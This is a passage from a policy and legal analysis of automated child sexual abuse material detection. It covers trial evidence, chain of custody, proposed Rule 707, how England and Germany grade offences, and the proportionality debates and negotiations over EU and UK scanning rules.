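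Reviewers could also help by writing a sentence that describes what makes a picture illegal. The sentence would show what the reviewer had seen, and police could put it in a warrant application. A second reviewer makes a wrong report less likely but doesn't change what police may open.

The company's review has to be voluntary. If the government compelled it, a court might treat the reviewers as government agents, in which case their viewing would no longer be a private search. A law that required scanning could raise the same problem.

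### Proving the case at trial

By trial, the original flag usually matters much less than what police found afterwards. In *Brillhart*, Google reported four files, and police later found 40 videos and 60 images on a memory card in the defendant's phone.

Prosecutors normally show the jury some of the material. Brillhart objected that it would enrage the jurors, and federal judges may exclude evidence if its unfair effect substantially outweighs its value. The trial judge allowed a limited number of images and clips, and Newsom upheld this because they helped prove what the files were and that Brillhart must have known it. Judges should ordinarily look at such images before ruling on an objection, but the court excused the trial judge for not doing so because Brillhart hadn't objected to any particular picture.

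#### Age and reality

If police have identified the child, an officer who knows the case can testify to the child's age. Otherwise, jurors may judge for themselves when the child is plainly young, and prosecutors may call a paediatrician when the child's age is less obvious. Doctors have often relied on the Tanner scale, which describes stages of puberty. James Tanner, who developed the scale, co-wrote a letter in 1998 warning that it was not designed for estimating age.

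At a federal trial in Puerto Rico in 2010, a paediatrician testified that the performer in the defendant's video was a minor. The performer then came to court with her passport, which showed that she had been an adult when the video was made, and prosecutors dropped the case. A classifier trained on experts' labels could make the same mistake, and its score would appear to support the expert.

In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court struck down a ban on images that only appear to show minors, so it matters whether the child is real. Under one of the main federal statutes, prosecutors must prove that making the picture involved a real child. Another statute covers computer images that a viewer could not tell from real ones, but generally gives defendants a defence if they prove that nobody used an actual child to make them. That defence isn't available for a picture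 altered to show an identifiable child.

Prosecutors can also charge people under obscenity law, which doesn't require that an image show a real child. But in February 2025 a federal judge in Wisconsin dismissed a charge of possessing obscene AI-generated images, holding that the Constitution protects having them privately at home. Charges of producing and distributing them remained, and the government appealed the dismissal.

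It may be hard to prove how someone made a picture. Most of the platform employees whom Pfefferkorn and Grossman interviewed for a 2025 paper thought AI-generated abuse images still had obvious signs of being synthetic. Techdirt reports that one said it was extremely difficult to tell whether such an image was wholly invented or based on a real child. Pfefferkorn expects companies facing fines for wrong labels might add a disclaimer that courts should not rely on the labels. A prosecutor would then need an expert or the original photograph.

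#### Knowing possession

A detector can show that a file was in an account, but not who put it there. Brillhart claimed that his roommate, who had his own conviction for possessing abuse material, had framed him. Prosecutors answered with records from the phone, which had downloaded abuse material within the same five and a half minutes in which Brillhart was taking selfies with it. On other days, someone using Brillhart's account name shared abuse material online while the roommate was in hospital after a stroke.

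The same kinds of record could help clear someone whose account was hijacked, for example by showing a login from another country. If a company sends only the image and the account name, police have to find this out later, perhaps after the login records are gone.

#### Chain of custody

Prosecutors must also show that the file presented in court is the one the company found. In *Lowers*, Google sent the files to NCMEC, which sent them to a sheriff's office in the wrong Virginia county. They stayed there for about half a year before going to police in another city. Each office has to record what it received and what it did with the files.

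An exact hash is most useful for showing that a file hasn't changed since it was reported. If the company records a SHA-256 hash when it makes the report, anyone can later recalculate the hash from the file and compare the two. Since 2017, the Federal Rules of Evidence have let a qualified person certify a digital copy in writing by this method, so prosecutors may not need to call a witness to authenticate it. A perceptual hash would be unsuitable because it can still match after small changes to the image.

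### Software output and proposed Rule 707

Raggi suggests that prosecutors might be able to tell a jury about a hash match itself if they first establish that the technology is sound. Under Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, whoever calls an expert must show that the testimony is more likely than not based on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. Judges often ask about known error rates, so an expert on a classifier should expect questions about its false positive rate and the images in its test set.

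But a prosecutor could try to present software's output without an expert. A proposed Rule 707 would hold such machine-generated evidence to the same conditions as expert testimony, with an exception for simple scientific instruments. The federal judiciary published the draft in August 2025 and took comments until February 2026. It still needs approval from judges, the Supreme Court and Congress, so on the normal timetable it could not take effect before December 2027.

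The rule would make little difference to most CSAM trials, because jurors can look at the picture. It would matter more if the picture was gone and only the detector's record remained, or if prosecutors used software to argue that an image was a real photograph. A record of a SHA-256 match could be strong evidence of what a missing file contained, if police held the listed original. A classifier score of 0.99 would be very weak evidence, because an image with that score on the example service has only about a 1 in 3,400 chance of being CSAM.

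### Grading and proof in England and Germany

English courts sort images into three categories for sentencing. Category A covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal, category B covers other sexual activity, and category C covers the remaining indecent images. For possession, the starting points are a year in prison for category A, 26 weeks for B and a community order for C. The category therefore strongly affects the sentence, but police and prosecutors don't need it to prove the crime.

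An English jury decides whether a picture is indecent and whether the person in it appears from the evidence as a whole to have been under 18. The Court of Appeal held in *R v Land* (1997) that jurors are usually as well placed as a doctor to judge the person's age. A realistic computer-generated image counts if the main impression is of a child, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the child exists. Defendants who say they never saw the image and had no reason to suspect what it was have to prove both.

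German law divides images by age instead. Possessing material that shows a child under 14 carries between three months and five years in prison, while for ages 14 to 17 the maximum is two years and a fine is possible. Mistaking a 15-year-old for a 13-year-old, or the reverse, can therefore change the offence, which it would not in England. German law has no fixed categories of severity, so judges weigh the content of the images when sentencing. Possessing realistic generated abuse images of children under 14 is illegal in Germany too.

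Neither England nor Germany has an equivalent of the American dispute over unopened files. An English judge may exclude evidence that would make the trial unfair, and German courts generally weigh the seriousness of a breach against the public interest in prosecuting the crime. An officer in either country who opens an unreviewed hash match is therefore much less likely than an American officer to put the case at risk.

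## Judging whether scanning a whole service is proportionate

Each day the example service scans almost 10 million innocent images to find about 30 that are illegal. Error rates help in judging whether that is justified, but they can't settle it, because people disagree about how much privacy is worth giving up to find an abused child.

Scanning private messages limits everyone's right to confidential communication. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights allows such a limit only if it has a basis in law, leaves the essence of the right intact, is necessary for an important aim and is proportionate to that aim. Scanning could fail this test even if it saves children, for example because a less intrusive method would save as many. The European Parliament and Council's *Temporary derogation from certain provisions of Directive 2002/58/EC* (2026), which currently permits scanning, states in its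 preamble that scanning interferes with the rights of all users, not just suspects.

### Objections from error volumes, privacy and misuse

Security researchers have sent the EU several open letters against scanning. The latest had 594 signatures by 1 December, according to The Brussels Times' *Nearly 600 researchers urge EU to reject 'Chat Control' proposal* (2026). The letter warns that an error rate of a few percentage points would expose the private information of millions of people.

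Published error rates are much lower than that. Even if every flag in Safe Online's account of Thorn's classifier was wrong, the false positive rate would have been only 0.016%. But the researchers' conclusion doesn't depend on error rates of a few per cent. If people in the EU sent a billion images a day through scanned services, a rate of 0.016% would produce 160,000 wrong flags a day, or 58 million a year.

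The argument about the number of errors is much weaker for known material, since Google's reviewers rejected only ten hash matches from the EU in all of 2024. The letter calls perceptual hashing "considerably less precise and secure than originally claimed". That is a fair criticism of the claim that PhotoDNA wrongly matches 1 image in 50 billion, but a hash with a far higher error rate can still raise few wrong flags. An earlier letter, which more than 500 scientists signed in September 2025, is more convincing when it says that no algorithm can detect unknown material "without committing a large number of errors", as quoted in Patrick Breyer's *‘Danger to Democracy’*.

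The privacy objection would hold even if detectors made no mistakes. The 2026 letter compares scanning to a camera in every living room that looks for domestic disputes and sends the footage to police. Such a camera would be intolerable even if it identified every dispute correctly. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil liberties groups, also objects to searching the messages of people nobody suspects of anything. The camera comparison fits classifiers well but hash matching less well, because hash matching is more like a camera that can recognise only scenes the police already have on file.

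The third objection is that governments could use the same software to look for other things. In *Bugs in our Pockets*, Abelson, Anderson and colleagues raise this about client-side scanning, in which software on the user's own phone checks pictures before they are encrypted. A government could press a company to add protest posters to the hash list, and users couldn't tell, because nobody can see from a hash what the picture shows. The objection applies at least as strongly to scanning for known material as to scanning for new material, because adding a hash to a list takes moments, whereas a classifier needs many examples before it can recognise something else.

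Some governments also object to giving companies this power. In a statement to the Council of the EU, which represents the member states, Italy strongly opposed letting private and largely non-European firms carry out mass scanning.

### The case that children need detection

When the EU's permission for scanning was about to lapse in April 2026, 247 organisations protested in Eurochild's *This is sadly no April Fool’s joke* (2026) that detection at scale was "indispensable". The Internet Watch Foundation's *Joint statement calling for a durable legal framework to protect children* (2026) argued that effective protection can't last without voluntary detection. Catherine De Bolle, the head of Europol, also expressed grave concerns, according to Agence Europe's *Europol fears a sharp slowdown in investigations into online child sexual abuse*.

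These groups have good reason to want software to look for abuse. User reports miss much of the abuse material that people trade in private, and the child may be too young or too frightened to tell anyone. Children also have their own privacy rights, and someone has an interest in stopping each new copy when images of their abuse have circulated for 20 years.

New material is more likely than known material to show a child whom nobody has identified, so finding it matters most. But the detectors for new material also make the most mistakes, which makes it hard to settle the dispute by comparing error rates.

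#### How many errors are acceptable?

In an earlier letter, academics predicted that nobody would be able to build a reliable scanner for users' devices within 10 to 20 years, and defined reliable as having "an acceptable number" of errors. The Canadian Centre for Child Protection replied that the academics never said what number would be acceptable. If they meant zero, they were holding these detectors to a stricter standard than society applies to radar guns, airport scanners or drug-sniffing dogs.

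The academics should have given a number, but the comparison with radar guns leaves out the base rate. Suppose 1 driver in 20 is speeding, and a radar gun has the same recall and false positive rate as the example service's detector, 80% and 0.1%. About 98% of the radar gun's flags would be right, compared with 0.24% on the example service. Image scanning also intrudes more on privacy, because a reviewer who opens a wrong flag may see somebody's child in the bath, while a radar gun only measures a car's speed on a public road.

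Human review can prevent most wrong reports, but it requires strangers to look at the flagged pictures, so it addresses the worry about false accusations better than the worry about privacy. A critic who wants to say how many errors are acceptable would need to state both how many innocent pictures reviewers may open for each abuse image they find and how many innocent people a company may report each year.

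### Judging each kind of harm and each design

Levy and Robinson, who were senior technical officials at GCHQ and its cybersecurity arm when they wrote their paper, think it is a mistake to argue for or against "scanning" in general, because adults who trade abuse images, strangers who groom children and teenagers who share pictures of themselves are different problems. Software that warns a child about a stranger's messages might never need to send anything to the company or the police, so it would carry much less risk than software that reports people.

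Levy and Robinson found no reason why client-side scanning couldn't be safe in many situations, whereas Abelson and colleagues had concluded that it creates serious security and privacy risks for everyone. They disagree partly about whom to trust. Levy and Robinson's proposed safeguards, such as a hash list that outsiders can audit, help only if companies and governments keep them in place after the software is on everyone's phone. Their approach at least makes it possible to accept one design and reject another.

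Wilde makes a similar distinction in the EU debate between whom a company scans and what it looks for. Scanning everyone means a low base rate, but better models, stricter thresholds and more reviewers can partly make up for it. Looking for new material creates a different problem, because nobody can test a detector on pictures that don't exist yet. In the European Commission's 2022 proposal for a permanent law, the conditions become stricter as the search becomes more intrusive, but the same sentence on reliability covers known material, new material and grooming. Wilde wants separate rules, with a credible plan for validating any detector of new material before a company may use it.

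Developers can estimate the accuracy of such a detector before deploying it, so Wilde goes too far in saying that it can't be established beforehand "even in principle". They can train a classifier on material from before 2025 and test it on unseen material that police found later. Once it is running, reviewers can measure its precision by checking its flags. These tests can't guarantee how it will perform next year, particularly if a new image generator appears, which is a reason to repeat them and to let permission expire if the results get worse.

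### The European Commission's verdict on the EU's own data

In 2025 the European Commission had to assess whether voluntary scanning of messages had been proportionate. It concluded that the data were "insufficient to provide a definitive answer", but added that there were "no indications that the derogation is not proportionate". (The derogation is the exception to the EU's privacy rules that makes the scanning legal.)

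Patrick Breyer calls this an argument from ignorance. In his view, legislators who suspend a fundamental right have to show that doing so is necessary, and they can't show that by pointing to missing data.

Breyer is right about the burden of proof. The Commission lacked some of the information it needed to look for signs of disproportion. Companies hadn't told it whether their technology was the least intrusive available, or whether they had completed the privacy assessments the law required. Member states had provided incomplete figures on children identified and people convicted.

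But he is wrong to suggest that the Commission relied only on missing data. It also pointed out that authorities had identified thousands of children in 2023 and 2024, and that companies had removed millions of images and videos. These figures are evidence of a benefit, but they don't show how many of the children police would have found anyway through user reports, seized devices or undercover work.

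The Commission also said it would be neither possible nor appropriate to judge proportionality by the number of children rescued. Without some minimum number, it's unclear what result could ever count against scanning, though it's understandable that nobody wants to say 50 rescued children would be too few. Comparing scanning with other methods would avoid having to set a minimum, because the comparison would depend only on which method finds more children for the same intrusion.

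The lapse in April 2026 may provide some of this evidence. If some companies stopped scanning messages for those months and others didn't, researchers could compare how many reports each sent and how many children police identified from them. Investigations can take a year or more, so the results won't be available soon.

### What EU law allows now

Since December 2020, the EU's rules on confidential communications have covered messaging apps and web-based email. Companies that scan these services therefore need an exception, which the EU first granted temporarily in 2021. The exception expired on 3 April 2026, after Parliament rejected an extension by 311 votes to 228, according to eucrim's *CSAM Regulation*.

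In its statement, Eurochild described the lapse as the end of detection on companies' "platforms", which was too broad. The exception applied to private communications, and companies could still scan public posts.

Parliament and the Council agreed on a new exception in July, which applies until 3 April 2028. Companies may look for known material, new material and grooming, on these main conditions:

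- The technology must be state of the art and intrude on privacy as little as possible. Software that scans text may look for patterns that suggest abuse, but must not work out what the messages mean.
- The company must assess the privacy risks beforehand and consult its data protection authority. Companies that already used a technology without having done so get eight months to finish, if they start within the first month.
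- A person must confirm new material or grooming before the company reports it.
- The company must limit errors "to the maximum extent possible" and correct the consequences without delay.
- It must tell users that it scans, let them complain, and delete the data within 12 months at most.

The condition on errors sets no maximum error rate. A classifier that was wrong in 99% of its flags could arguably meet it if no better one existed, although a court might still find its use disproportionate. The rule on human confirmation doesn't cover known material, so a company may report a hash match without anyone opening the file. That is reasonable if the hash list and the matching threshold are sound, but the law sets no separate test for either.

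#### Encrypted messages are exempt

A company can't scan end-to-end encrypted messages on its own servers, because it can't read them. It would have to scan the pictures on the user's phone.

The new rules exempt communications to which end-to-end encryption "is, has been or will be applied". Parliament added this exemption in July and the Council accepted it, according to CADE's *Council of the EU approves interim rules to resume voluntary detection*. The words "will be" matter most because they cover client-side scanning, which checks a picture just before it is encrypted. WhatsApp and Signal are among the exempt apps, according to Euronews' *EU temporarily extends controversial chat-scanning regime until 2028* (2026).

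The exemption protects the privacy of everyone who uses these apps, including children who confide in an adult they trust. It also limits what scanning can achieve, since people who trade abuse images can move to an encrypted app. Scanning will then mostly catch people who are careless or don't know they are being scanned. This somewhat weakens the case for scanning the remaining services, but companies that scan still find a great deal of abuse material.

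### Three narrower options

Lawmakers could permit less scanning than the current EU rules do by restricting it to known material, public content or suspects. The next table compares these options on the example service, using hash matching and the classifier's stricter setting. It assumes that 3 million of the 10 million daily images are public and contain 6 of the 30 CSAM images, and that judges approve scanning of 1,000 suspects, who upload 2,000 images a day, also containing 6 of the 30.

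| What the service scans | Images scanned a day | CSAM found | Wrong flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, for known and new material | 10 million | 25.6 | 1,000 |
| Everything, for known material only | 10 million | 19 | practically none |
| Public images, for known and new material | 3 million | 5.1 | 300 |
| Suspects' images, for known and new material | 2,000 | 5.1 | 0.2 |

The last two rows depend on the invented shares, which nobody has measured on a real service, but the rest of the comparison is more general. Searching only for known material removes nearly all the wrong flags but scans just as many people. Scanning only suspects reduces both the wrong flags and the number of people scanned.

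Birgit Sippel, the member of the European Parliament responsible for extending the ePrivacy derogation, proposed confining it to known, hashed material and ending it in April 2027, according to Agence Europe's *MEP Birgit Sippel proposing to extend derogation from ePrivacy Directive*. This would deal with most of the objection about the number of errors, but not the objection to searching everyone. It would also miss a child whose pictures nobody has listed yet. On the example service, the classifier finds 6.6 more images a day, and about 150 innocent pictures are opened for each one.

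Scanning only public content does much less harm to privacy, because a reviewer who opens a wrongly flagged post sees nothing that its owner hadn't already shown to strangers. A false police report would still harm the person just as much. Scanning only public content would also miss abuse images that people trade in private.

According to Paulic's *Political negotiations between EU Council and European Parliament over child sexual abuse*, Parliament has argued since 2023 that detection should require a court order and target users already linked to such offences. The 594 researchers support limiting scans to suspects identified by a judicial authority. This answers most of their objections, because it raises the base rate and leaves everyone else's messages unscanned. But police first need a reason to suspect someone, and at present that reason is often a report from a company that scans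 everyone. If the scanning stopped, police would have to find more suspects through user reports, undercover work and seized devices.

A company could also use a mixed design, matching everyone's unencrypted images against a hash list but running a classifier only on accounts with a confirmed match or a credible user report. This would find less new material than running the classifier on everyone, but reviewers would see pictures from far fewer innocent people. Anyone who objects to searching people without suspicion would still object to the hash matching.

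### How the UK limits scanning to public content

The UK regulator Ofcom has mostly chosen the public-content option. Its codes of practice under the Online Safety Act, which took effect in March 2025, recommend perceptual hash matching for known CSAM on three groups of services:

- services with more than 7 million monthly UK users and at least a medium risk of hosting such images
- services with more than 700,000 monthly UK users and a high risk
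- file-storage and file-sharing services with a high risk, whatever their size

A company may use other measures if they meet its legal duties, but following the codes is the safest way to comply. The recommendation covers only content that users share publicly, because the Act doesn't let Ofcom use a code to recommend such scanning of private communications. The planned rule on new material has the same limit.

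Ofcom has the power to order a company to use an accredited detector, including on private messages. If Ofcom accredits a detector, the UK will face the same dispute over encryption as the EU.

### Negotiations on a permanent EU law

In May 2022, the European Commission proposed a permanent law that would have let authorities order companies to scan, including on encrypted services. The member states dropped those orders from their version in 2025 and kept voluntary scanning. *Trilog zur Chatkontrolle geht in entscheidende Phase* (Meister, 2026) describes the choice since then as one between letting companies scan everyone and making them scan suspects.

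The sides in this debate aren't simply supporters of privacy and supporters of child protection. In December 2025 Magnus Brunner, the EU commissioner for home affairs, said he preferred Parliament's version, which would scan far fewer people but wouldn't let companies refuse. He also said he was disappointed that the member states wanted only voluntary detection.

In February 2026 the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the EU's privacy watchdog, asked lawmakers to fix the temporary rules and prevent indiscriminate scanning (*Extension of interim rules to combat child sexual abuse online*, 2026). Parliament, the Council and the Commission ended a sixth round of talks on 29 September without agreeing on private chats (Rudl, *EU-Staaten und Parlament weiter uneins*, 2026). In late November, Parliament was still insisting on targeted scanning with a judge's approval.

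The next round of negotiations is due on 8 December. The negotiators had provisionally left encrypted messages out of the law, according to *Encryption and the scope of voluntary scanning in the EU's Chat Control* (2026), a digest on a community news site. But the German Bar Association warns that a new proposal from Ireland, which is chairing the Council, would drop the explicit protection of encryption from the section on voluntary scanning. The association fears this would permit client-side scanning, Reuter (2026) reports in *Zivilgesellschaft warnt vor Ausweitung der Überwachung*. It wants detection limited to known material and named suspects, and only on a judge's order, which combines two of the narrower options.

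The negotiators are also discussing adopting both voluntary scanning of everyone and broader detection orders. Konstantin Macher of the German group Digitale Gesellschaft told Reuter that adopting both would not be a compromise, because the dispute is about which one to have. Supporters could reply that the two serve different purposes, since scanning finds people nobody suspected, while an order forces an unwilling company to help investigate a suspect.

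Under the member states' version, the Commission would have three years to assess whether compulsory detection is necessary and feasible, using evidence of the technology's accuracy. The error ratios that companies reported for 2024 would not be enough for this assessment, because they don't measure how much CSAM the detectors missed.
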